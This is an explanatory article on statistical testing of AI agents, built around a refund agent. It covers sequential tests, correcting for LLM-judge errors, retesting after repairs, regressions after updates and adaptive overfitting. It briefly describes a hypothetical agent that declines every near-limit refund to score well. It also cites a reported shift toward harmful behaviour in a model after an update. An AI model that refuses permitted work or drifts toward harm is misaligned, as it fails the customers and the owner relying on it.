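A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every trial while still controlling the error rates. Bhardwaj uses the best-known one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, then tracks how much more likely the results are under one rate than the other.

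For the refund agent, suppose these rates are 1% and 5%, and both error risks are 10%. The owner starts with a ratio of 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, because a success has a probability of 0.95 for the bad agent and 0.99 for the good one. Each failure multiplies it by 5, because a failure is five times as probable for the bad agent. The agent passes when the ratio falls to 1/9 and fails when it reaches (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9, where 0.1 is the error risk.

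With no failures, the ratio first falls below 1/9 after 54 trials, because 0.9596⁵⁴ is about 0.108. About 39 successes undo the effect of one failure, because 0.9596³⁹ is almost exactly 1/5. The table gives the stopping points.

| Failures so far | Successes needed to pass | Fails if successes so far are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | cannot fail yet |
| 1 | 93 | cannot fail yet |
| 2 | 132 | 24 |
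| 3 | 171 | 63 |

A clean run has to be longer here than in the 45-trial test because the agent can also pass later, after one or more failures, which adds to the false-pass risk. The test is still usually short. On average, a 99% agent needs about 70 trials and a 95% agent a little over 40, while the fixed plan that controls both risks about equally well takes 105. Bhardwaj found that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78% in experiments with three kinds of agent.

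If an agent's true pass rate lies between the two rates, the test can run for a long time. At a true pass rate of 97.5%, the ratio doesn't drift in either direction, and the two verdicts are about equally likely. The owner should therefore set a maximum number of trials in advance and decide what the verdict will be if the test reaches it. The owner should also randomize the order of the requests, because if the easy ones come first, the agent may pass before it gets a hard one.

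### Mistakes by an automatic judge

All these calculations assume that the evaluator scores each trial correctly. When the output is free text, such as a reply to an angry customer, evaluators often use another language model as a judge, and these judges make mistakes. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, distinguishes a judge's random errors, which average out over many trials, from its bias, which more trials don't reduce. For example, a judge that always gives higher scores to longer replies will still do so after 10,000 trials.

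Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by measuring the judge. People label a small set of outputs, and the evaluator uses the labels to estimate two rates: the share of real failures that the judge flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR). If the agent's true failure rate is f, the judge will flag

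FPR + (TPR − FPR) × f

of its outputs. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of correct decisions. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time will then have 8.3% of its decisions flagged, so the limit for flagged decisions has to move from 5% to 8.3%. If the owner kept it at 5%, even an agent with a true pass rate of 98.5% would usually fail. A judge that misses 40% of failures and rarely flags correct decisions would have the opposite effect, and agents well below the threshold would pass.

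The two rates are themselves estimates, so Feng and colleagues make the limit stricter. Let a be the acceptable failure rate, a′ the moved limit, n the number of outputs that only the judge scores, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of failures and correct outputs in the human-labelled set. For a false-pass risk of 5%, the agent passes if the share of flagged outputs is below

a′ − 1.645 × √[ a′(1−a′)/n + a²·TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ + (1−a)²·FPR(1−FPR)/n₀ ].

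The first term under the root accounts for random variation in the judged set, and the other two account for uncertainty about the judge. Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more outputs.

Suppose people check 400 of the agent's decisions and find 12 failures, and the judge scores another 5,000. With the judge above, the limit for flagged decisions is 6.5%. An agent that fails 3% of the time will have about 6.6% of its decisions flagged, which is just over the limit. The same agent would pass on the 400 human labels alone, because the limit for a direct test of that size is 3.2%. Adding the 5,000 judged decisions weakens the evidence, mainly because nobody knows exactly how many false alarms to subtract. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of correct decisions, about 3.7% of the agent's decisions would be flagged, against a limit of 4.3%, and the judge would be worth using.

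Feng and colleagues derived a general condition for when a judge helps, and found the same pattern in experiments with toxic comments and unsafe replies. Their method did much better than human labels alone when the judge was good, but not when it was poor. A test given the judge's true error rates always did better than their method, a difference they call the oracle gap. Prediction-powered inference, an alternative that uses the human labels to correct the judge's average directly, usually produced fewer false fails than their method but gives less information about what is wrong with the judge. Feng and colleagues caution that their formula relies on a normal approximation that may be poor when failures are rare, as they are with a high threshold. An evaluator who compares several judges should choose between them using separate data.

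Mouzouni uses a person instead of an automatic judge. The system answers each question several times, and the person checks only its most frequent answer to each of 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on school arithmetic. This method requires little human checking, but it describes a system that takes a vote among its own answers, whereas the refund agent acts on its first one. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible batches of questions, so it is weaker than it looks. Fifty correct answers out of 50 give a reliability level of 98%, but by the zero-failure formula they support only 95.5% at 90% confidence.

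### Dependent trials and several claims at once

The formulas also assume that trials are independent. GS and colleagues could ensure this by resetting their simulator before each run and drawing a new starting position and new noise. Independence is easy to get wrong when testing agents. Suppose the owner's 45 clean trials came from only nine requests, each run five times. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6 among runs of the same request, they are equivalent to about 13 independent trials, which support a pass rate of only about 84% at 90% confidence. For a zero-failure test, it is safest to use 45 different requests once each.

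A graded test often covers several conditions, and each adds a chance of error. GS and colleagues ran each program 10,000 times under each of nine combinations of noise in the robot's sensors and movements. To be 90% confident in all nine results together, they allowed each result a ninth of the 10% risk of error. Their limit was a 5% failure rate. One program for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of runs without noise, but they rejected it because the upper bound on its true failure rate was 5.1%. In a single test at 90% confidence, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the program would have passed.

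Whether the owner needs this correction depends on how they will use the results. Suppose one test covers ordinary requests and another covers requests near the 14-day limit. If the owner will use the agent only for the kinds of request it passes, they should split the risk between the tests, which takes 59 clean trials in each instead of 45. If the agent must pass both tests before it handles anything, no correction is necessary, because an agent below the threshold on one kind of request would still have to pass that test by luck. But requiring both passes makes false fails more likely. An agent that gets 98% of both kinds right would pass two 45-trial tests only 16% of the time.

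### Margins too small to test

The number of trials needed depends mostly on how far the agent's success rate is from the pass threshold, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. With a 95% threshold and both error risks at 10%, it takes about 250 trials to distinguish an agent with a 98% success rate from one at the threshold. It takes about 2,800 trials for an agent at 96% and about 12,000 for one at 95.5%.

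Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, met the same problem when they compared ways for an agent to recover from a mistake, such as retrying a step or checking the result. They named an action the best only if its lead was too large to put down to chance. In simulations with a true lead of 40 percentage points, they could identify the winner 97.9% of the time after 128 runs per action. With a lead of 6 points, they could do so less than 0.1% of the time even after 512 runs. They estimate that detecting the leads of 5 to 10 points typical of such experiments would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action. Their rule uses a cautious bound that works for any success rate, so a more specialised test would need fewer runs, but small leads would still take many runs to detect.

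Bhardwaj puts the cost of one complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, 2,800 trials would cost $14,000 to $42,000. A run on a simple refund request should cost far less, but the owner may still have to accept more false fails or less confidence. It may also be cheaper to improve the agent than to prove it is barely good enough, since an agent with a 99% success rate needs only about 100 trials.

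### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a refund agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from a common requirement that a critical system on a passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is reasonable, since 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that failure rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. But it is hard to know whether a system meets the requirement.

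Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor had no idea beforehand how often it would fail. Littlewood and Strigini show that, under one way of representing this ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. After a thousand clean hours, the program therefore has even odds of running cleanly for another thousand. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. The result is similar for separate trials. If the shop owner starts by treating every possible pass rate as equally likely, then after 45 clean trials the chance that the next m requests all go well is 46/(46 + m). For a week of 1,000 requests, that chance is about 4%.

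Finding and fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a military-style command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

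Littlewood and Strigini also consider evidence from outside the test. Even if all ten of a developer's earlier projects met the requirement, an assessor who started with no opinion would put the chance that the next one will at only 11/12. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Building several versions of a program and comparing their outputs helps, but different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini think combining all this evidence would raise confidence only slightly.

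#### The Bayesian reply

The formula assumes that the assessor knows nothing before the test, but assessors usually know something. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states a prior, which is how probable they considered each failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results. A short test can support a strong claim if the prior is strong enough.

People find it hard to state a complete prior honestly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a method that needs only a partial prior and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose that before the test, the shop owner is 75% sure that the agent gets at least 99% of requests right. The worst case that fits this belief is a 75% chance that the agent's pass rate is exactly 99% and a 25% chance that it is just below 95%. The odds that the rate is 99% start at 3 to 1, and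 each success multiplies them by 0.99/0.95. After 27 clean trials, they reach 9 to 1, so the owner can be 90% sure that the agent meets the threshold. An owner who started out 50% sure would need 54 clean trials, as in the sequential test, and one who started out 20% sure would need 87.

The test does need fewer trials, but only because of the prior. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this reply. In their example, an assessor who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that the system has even odds of running a million hours without failure, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins. They accept such a belief only if it has a scientific basis. New conditions make that basis harder to establish, because most of the earlier evidence comes from the original conditions. If the owner is 75% sure because the agent did well with the old database, using that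 figure as the prior means assuming part of what the test is supposed to find out.

Doubts about whether trials are independent make the problem worse. Salako and Zhao let the assessor give some probability to failures coming in clusters. In the extreme case, a system that starts well keeps succeeding for the whole test, whatever its long-run failure rate, so a clean run of any length reveals almost nothing. This could happen if the test cases are all easy, or if the checking program misses failures. If failures are independent, even a very good system is less likely to avoid them all in a longer run. After enough clean trials, clustering therefore becomes a more likely explanation, and the assessor's confidence in the system begins to fall.

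A system simple enough that it could have no faults is an exception, because a fault-free system would also produce a clean run of any length. Confidence then keeps rising as the clean run gets longer, but only up to a limit. If an assessor starts out 70% sure that there are no faults and gives a 10% probability to clustered failures, the limit is about 87.5%. In some of Salako and Zhao's examples with self-driving cars, an assessor ends up more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because isolated failures rule out the extreme form of clustering.

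Software agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, since thousands of copies can run at once. Testing a 99.9% threshold with no failures allowed takes 3,000 trials, which is affordable if each run costs a few cents. For 99.999%, the owner would need about 300,000 different requests and would almost certainly have to generate them with a program. If the program never produces a certain type of request, failures on that type alone could exceed what the threshold allows.

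Littlewood and Strigini advise designing systems so that nobody has to rely on such a figure. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety systems. The shop can apply the same principle by capping the refunds the agent may pay on its own and holding each payment for a day so that a clerk can cancel it.

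## Testing again after a failure or a change to the system

Suppose the refund agent gets 44 of its 45 trials right but, in the other, pays a refund 16 days after purchase, two days too late. It has failed the zero-failure test. Which test the shop owner should run next depends on why the agent failed and what has changed since.

| Situation | What to run | Earlier results that still count |
|---|---|---|
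| The failure looks like bad luck | Only the extra trials the plan already allowed | All of them, including the failure |
| The test was faulty | Every scenario the fault could have affected | Those the fault could not have affected |
| Someone has repaired the agent | The failed request, new requests of the same kind, requests it used to get right, and a full test on new requests | The failure, and the successes only with caution |
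| The model, tools, rules or surroundings have changed | Old requests on both versions, then a full test under the new conditions | Old results, but only as a baseline |

### Bad luck and faulty tests

The number of trials and the pass mark already allow for chance. The owner may be right that a particular failure was due to chance, since even an agent that gets 98% of requests right sometimes fails. But excusing that failure makes the test easier for worse agents to pass. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% has about a 10% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 45 trials, and about a 33% chance if the owner excuses one failure.

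Running the failed request again is still useful for diagnosis. If the agent gets it wrong every time, it has a permanent fault, and if it gets it wrong in 5 of 25 runs, it has an occasional one. But these runs can't replace the original result. Bhardwaj points out that a single success may be luck, just as a single failure may be. An owner who reruns only the failures will correct the unlucky failures but still count the lucky successes.

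If the test itself was faulty, for example because the answer key was wrong or nobody reset the database before the trial, the result isn't evidence about the agent. The owner can set the result aside, but has to look for the same fault in the other scenarios, including those the agent passed. Developers have a strong motive to find faults in a test only when their agent has failed it. The owner should therefore write down before the test what will count as a fault, and ask someone who doesn't know how the agent did to check the scenarios.

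### How retakes inflate false passes

An agent with a true pass rate of 95% has about a 10% chance of passing the 45-trial test. If it can retake the whole test with new requests, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. A developer who submits ten different versions of the agent, each with a true pass rate of 95%, likewise has a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Retesting helps much worse agents less. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% has only about an 8% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. But Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, note that a system will eventually pass if testers repeat the test often enough, even if nobody repairs it.

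Extending a failed test has a milder effect. If the owner switches from 45 trials to 77 after one failure, the 95% agent's chance of passing rises from 10% to 14.5%. The agent can pass by getting the first 45 right, with a probability of 9.9%. It can also fail once in the first 45 and then get the next 32 right, with a probability of 45 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷⁶, or 4.6%.

Banning retakes would reject many good agents. An agent that succeeds on 98% of trials has a 40% chance of passing a single 45-trial test, but a 79% chance of passing at least one of three. The owner can allow retakes and still limit the risk by planning for them in advance.

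One way is to fix the number of attempts and divide the 10% risk equally among them. With three attempts, an agent must complete 67 trials without a failure to pass any one of them. The 98% agent then has a 59% chance of passing within three attempts.

If the owner doesn't want to fix the number of attempts in advance, the first attempt can use half of the 10% risk, the next can use half of what is left, and so on. The first three attempts then need 59, 72 and 86 clean trials, and each later attempt needs 13 or 14 more than the one before. The total risk never exceeds 10%, even if repairs change the agent between attempts, because each attempt limits the risk for the version being tested.

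The owner can also plan the extension in advance. If the rule is to pass the agent after 52 clean trials, or after 88 trials with one failure, the combined risk is 9.9%. A sequential test accounts for checking the results after every trial.

### Keeping the failure on record

Restarting the same test from zero after a repair discards the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it may be less strict than it seems. Littlewood and Wright met this problem with software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely in an emergency. The company that ran the reactor wanted to show that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (situations that require a shutdown). For 99% confidence, this takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so a failure would stop the test until engineers had repaired the software.

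Littlewood and Wright propose to keep the failure on record and to assume that the repair changed nothing. They start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After N demands without a failure, the chance that the next m all succeed is then (N + 1)/(N + 1 + m). If one of the N demands failed, the chance is

(N + 1)/(N + 1 + m) × N/(N + m),

and each further failure adds another factor of the same kind.

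One of their requirements is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed. They chose 46 because this requirement also takes 4,602 demands without a failure at the start (4,603/4,649 is 99.01%). After one failure, the two factors multiply to 99.01% only if each is about 99.5%, which roughly doubles the total number of demands, N, to 9,229. After two failures, N rises to 13,855. Even if the software fails on the last of the 4,602 demands, the repaired version needs 4,627 more without a failure. Restarting from zero would require only 4,602, so it is always less cautious under this requirement.

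If the requirement is instead 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the software needs 6,635 demands in total after one failure and 8,402 after two. It needs 5,635 more clean demands after a failure on the 1,000th demand but only 2,033 more after a failure on the 4,602nd, so restarting is stricter if the failure comes late. Littlewood and Wright prefer the requirement about future demands, because users want to know how the system will perform. A 99% bound on the failure rate leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher and doesn't show how much higher.

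The choice also affects the chance of a false pass. Suppose software fails on one demand in 1,000 on average and the repairs never improve it. Its chance of passing within three attempts is 3.0% if the testers repeat the original test, 2.1% if they use the totals for 99% confidence in the failure rate, and about 1.05% if they use the totals for 46 future demands. The last figure is barely higher than the chance of passing in a single attempt.

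For the shop owner, the same calculation gives a chance of 46/56, or 82%, that the next ten requests all go well after 45 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the owner needs 97 trials in total to reach the same figure, and if two fail, 148.

In *An optimal statistical testing policy for software reliability demonstration of safety-critical systems*, Tal, Bendell and McCollin allow the tester to restart from zero after a failure. Their policy aims to maximise the chance of passing before a deadline. After each failure, the tester either repairs the software and starts again or continues testing the unrepaired version towards a longer total. In one example, the software fails once in 3,000 hours on average, which is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing the required 3,000 hours without a failure. Giving such software another attempt seems fair.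 However, Tal and colleagues also assume that the failure rate hardly changes from one version to the next. Under that assumption, restarting gives the software another chance to pass without making it much more reliable, which helps both good and bad software to pass.

#### A more cautious calculation

Few assessors believe that all failure rates are equally likely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) repeats the calculation for an assessor who gives probabilities only for three ranges of the failure rate: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and anything higher. Each range gets the probability it would have if all rates were equally likely, so the highest range gets 99.99%. The calculation then assumes the worst possible distribution within each range.

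For the requirement of 46 future demands, the totals are 46,861 demands with no failures, 52,320 with one and 75,760 with two. The first total is about ten times Littlewood and Wright's because, in the worst case, nearly all the probability falls on a failure rate only slightly too high to meet the requirement. Ruling out such a rate takes a very long test.

With these totals, restarting from zero can be more cautious than keeping the failure on record. If the software fails on demand 30,000, it needs 22,320 more clean demands if the failure stays on record, but 46,861 after a restart. Restarting is less cautious only if the failure comes within roughly the first 5,460 demands. Littlewood and Wright's conclusion therefore depends on the beliefs they start from. With some starting beliefs, even an endless clean run would not be enough after a single failure. In this example, that happens if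 the middle range extends beyond about 2.2 in 10,000.

### Repairs that help and repairs that do harm

The assumption that a repair changes nothing is deliberately pessimistic. Littlewood and Wright defend it because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. The limited evidence they cite suggests that some software faults cause failures thousands of times less often than others, so removing one may make almost no difference. But a repair can help a lot. If the refund agent fails on 5% of requests, and two fifths of these are gift-card orders that it always gets wrong, fixing how it handles gift cards lowers the failure rate to 3%.

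A repair can also make the system worse, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model doesn't allow for this. The table covers the case where the refund agent has a true pass rate of 95%, fails on the 40th trial and is then repaired. It gives the repaired agent's chance of passing under each of three rules.

| Rule after the repair | Clean trials still needed | Repair raises the rate to 99% | Rate stays at 95% | Repair lowers it to 90% |
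|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 77 trials | 37 | 69% | 15% | 2.0% |
| Restart from zero | 45 | 64% | 10% | 0.9% |
| One failure in 97 trials | 57 | 56% | 5% | 0.2% |

The 77-trial rule counts the unrepaired agent's successes toward the repaired agent's total. That is risky if the repair did harm, so the owner should never require fewer clean trials of a repaired agent than of a new one. Littlewood and Wright's totals for future demands meet this condition automatically. The 97-trial rule is only a small burden on a well-repaired agent when the failure comes late. If the agent had failed on the fifth trial, it would need 92 more clean trials, and even an agent with a 99% success rate would have only a 40% chance of completing them without a failure. None of these rules reliably catches a rare new fault. For example, a fault that affects 1% of requests would go unnoticed in 57 trials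 more than half the time.

Gaver, Glazebrook and colleagues (2000), in *Probability Models for Sequential-Stage System Reliability Growth via Failure Mode Removal*, make the opposite assumption, that engineers remove every defect they find. They model equipment such as missiles, and one of their rules ends the testing after a run of successes, for example three in a row. The finished system often had more than an 80% or 90% chance of working in the field. Gaver and colleagues call their results probably optimistic, since real repairs can introduce new defects. If the repairs achieved nothing, the same rule would allow retesting until the system passed, and a system that works half the time would get three successes in a row after 14 tests on average.

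Gaver and colleagues also describe how one defect can hide another. The equipment they study works in stages, and a failure at one stage ends the test before the later stages run. Similarly, if the refund agent can't find an order, it never applies the return policy. After someone repairs the lookup, the agent may misapply the policy to those orders. That fault was there before the repair, even though the repair may seem to have caused it. This is one reason to rerun the full test after a repair, not just the step that failed.

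### Checking the repair itself

Before anyone repairs the agent, the owner should measure how often it fails the request. If it fails in 20% of runs, an unrepaired agent has an 80% chance of getting the next run right, so one success after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. It takes 11 successful runs in a row to bring the chance that an unrepaired agent would pass them all below 10% (0.8¹¹ is 8.6%).

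Those 11 runs show only that the agent can now handle that one request. Suppose it paid the late refund because it counted working days instead of calendar days. The developer adds the request and its correct answer to the agent's instructions as an example. The agent now declines that refund but may still pay one requested 15 or 17 days after purchase. The owner can check for this with new requests near the limit that involve other dates, products and public holidays. Some should come 12 or 13 days after purchase, when the shop ought to pay. Otherwise an agent that had learned to decline everything near the limit would get a perfect score.

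The developer shouldn't see these requests before the test, because a repair can also fit them too closely. The owner should report the results on these requests separately.

*AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), recommends adding every failure found in use to a permanent test set, and confirming that the set catches the failure before the repair goes live. It also recommends checking previously repaired failures first when the underlying model changes, because an instruction that solved a problem for one model may not work with the next.

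### Finding what an update has broken

A regression test reruns old tasks after a change to check whether the system has lost an ability. This can't show how the system performs under new conditions, so *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set with shifted conditions.

An average score can hide losses because gains elsewhere cancel them out. A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers lost this way. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in five updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but every update also broke tasks that the old model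 had solved. In HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 tasks, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them. In MBPP, another set of programming tasks, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and each update broke 17 to 40. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current leading models.

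Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips from signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer. No signal worked well for every kind of task and every update. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of tasks back to the old model, but the gains clearly outweighed the losses in only one. An owner who wants to know what an update has broken therefore has to rerun the old tasks.

Some flips happen by chance. If the old and new refund agents each have a 98% chance of getting any request right, a comparison on 200 requests will show about four negative flips even though nothing has changed. The owner can measure how often this happens by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, in which repeated runs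 of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. After an update, the owner should run any flipped request several more times on both versions before concluding that the agent has lost an ability.

The choice of requests also matters. Gift-card orders make up 2% of the shop's business, so a random set of 200 requests contains about four. If an update halved the agent's success rate on these orders, the agent would still have a 6% chance of getting all four right. With 30 gift-card orders in the set, that chance would be about one in a billion.

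*RADE* adds a measure that needs no answer key: the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. For the refund agent, the outcomes are to pay, decline or pass the request to a clerk. When the return period falls from 30 days to 14, the outcome should change only for requests made 15 to 30 days after purchase, and the owner can inspect any other change. The measure doesn't show which version is right, and it misses some errors, such as a refund of the wrong amount. The regression test still needs an updated answer key for the 15-to-30-day range.

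If the shop changes both the model and the instructions, Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the old instructions first, and changing the instructions only once those results are stable. They would test every prompt in the system after a change of model, but if only one prompt is new, they would test that prompt and any that depend on its output.

### Evidence from updated systems

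A newer model may do worse than an older one when the instructions were tuned for the older one. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. For each set of instructions, they changed only the model. With one set, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut the share of correct grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one group of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With instructions that broke the task into separate questions, the same switch raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first group and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second.

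In the first case, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that loss would be too small to explain a fall of more than 20 points. The figure must be a share of all grades, so the newer model got about half of the older model's correct grades wrong. Far fewer grades went from right to wrong after small updates, such as 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

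These results also matter when a language model is the judge. If the judge changes between two tests, the agent's score can change even though the agent is the same. Yu and colleagues conclude that a judge must be compared with human grades again after every update. The shop owner should keep the decisions that people have already labelled and test the new judge on them before it scores anything else.

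A system can also get worse when its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that the company made in March and April 2026 to the software around its models in Claude Code, a programming agent:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained, and the company reversed the change on April 7.
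- On March 26, it changed the agent to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the agent discard its reasoning on every later turn as well, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of automatic test.
- On April 16, it told the agent to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the instruction four days later.

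The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which an ordinary test would rarely include, and the tests of the short-message instruction had covered too few tasks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions, and removes lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality.

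Sometimes the owner doesn't know that anything has changed. Providers can alter a model's weights, safety rules or servers without changing the address through which customers reach it, as *Test Before You Deploy* points out. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a probable case. It ran the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, and found a strong effect in May but none in June. It attributes the difference to an unannounced update, though it infers this only from its own results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a similar case, in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

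Regular testing is the main defence against such changes. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing daily and investigating if a score falls by more than 5% within a week. A small daily test would trigger many false alarms under that rule. With 100 requests a day and a true pass rate that stays at 95%, a day's score will be at least five points below the score a week earlier about 7% of the time. The owner could use more requests or compare weekly averages.

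### When rules require another test

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires appropriate testing of any change made to a weapon after its initial operational testing, to make sure that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers must also identify any new operating states, or modes in which the weapon can run. The Pentagon's testing office can order separate tests of each new or revised state, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

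The directive also requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor the environment in which the weapon operates, as well as its design, to identify when more testing is necessary. For the refund agent, a similar rule would require a new test when customers start sending requests through their own AI assistants, even if the shop had changed nothing. The directive's section on testing doesn't set a pass rate or a number of trials.

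Some changes also take a system outside its earlier approval. Certain autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials before development and again before use. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. These requirements may soon change or may already have changed. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

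## Using the same hidden scenarios more than once

Each re-test on new requests means writing and checking more of them, so the shop owner may be tempted to run the repaired agent on the old hidden set. The developer hasn't seen those requests but has seen the scores. If the scores influence which version the developer submits next, that version is no longer independent of the hidden set, and its score will tend to be too high. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and unlike contamination, it can happen without anyone leaking a request.

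Suppose the developer makes 20 versions of the refund agent by changing details of its instructions, and each has a true pass rate of 95%. The owner runs them all on the same 200 hidden requests and reports the scores. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will score 97.6% on average, by luck. The developer then keeps that version and makes 20 variations of it, even though it is no better than the others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "winner's curse" for this kind of gap between a winner's score and its performance on fresh data.

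### Beating a hidden test with coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far scores alone can take someone who knows nothing about the task. In their simulation, a competition has 12,000 yes-or-no questions. The organiser scores each submission on 4,000 of them and saves the other 8,000 for the end. A participant then does the following:

1. Submit many lists of answers, each chosen by tossing a coin for every question.
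2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the lists that remain.

A random list scores 50% on the 4,000 questions, give or take about 0.8 points. The lists kept in the second step average about 50.6%, so each is slightly better than chance on any given question. A majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list should score about 57% after 400 submissions and about 61% after 1,000. On the other 8,000 questions it still scores about 50%, because none of the earlier scores depended on them.

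The false advantage grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored questions. Rounding the scores prevents this only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here.

Ordinary caution can have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could be expected to predict the labels of new examples correctly more than half the time. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them to predict the label. The combination scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had checked each attribute against the held-out data as a safeguard, but using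 those data to choose the attributes made them useless for testing the final combination.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a method, which they call Thresholdout, that reveals as little as possible about the hidden data. The developer has full access to the training data and can ask for the score of any model. For each request, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the model's score on the training data and on the hidden data.
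2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as four points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the training score.
4. If it is larger, return the hidden score with some noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose a version of the refund agent gets 97% of the developer's own requests right and 95.5% of the hidden ones. The developer receives "97%" and learns only that the two scores are close. If the hidden score were 90%, the developer would receive a figure near 90%, and the budget would shrink.

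In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The method can answer very many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. By the paper's formula, answering 100 questions to within five points, with 90% confidence and a budget of one, would take about five million hidden examples. The settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, according to the paper.

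Thresholdout is also a poor final test for the shop. Its answer may be four points too high, so the shop can't use it to determine whether an agent meets a 95% threshold. If the developer's requests follow the old policy while the hidden ones follow the new policy, the two scores may differ because the agent has lost capability. Each such difference would use some of the budget, so the developer's set needs some requests under the new conditions too.

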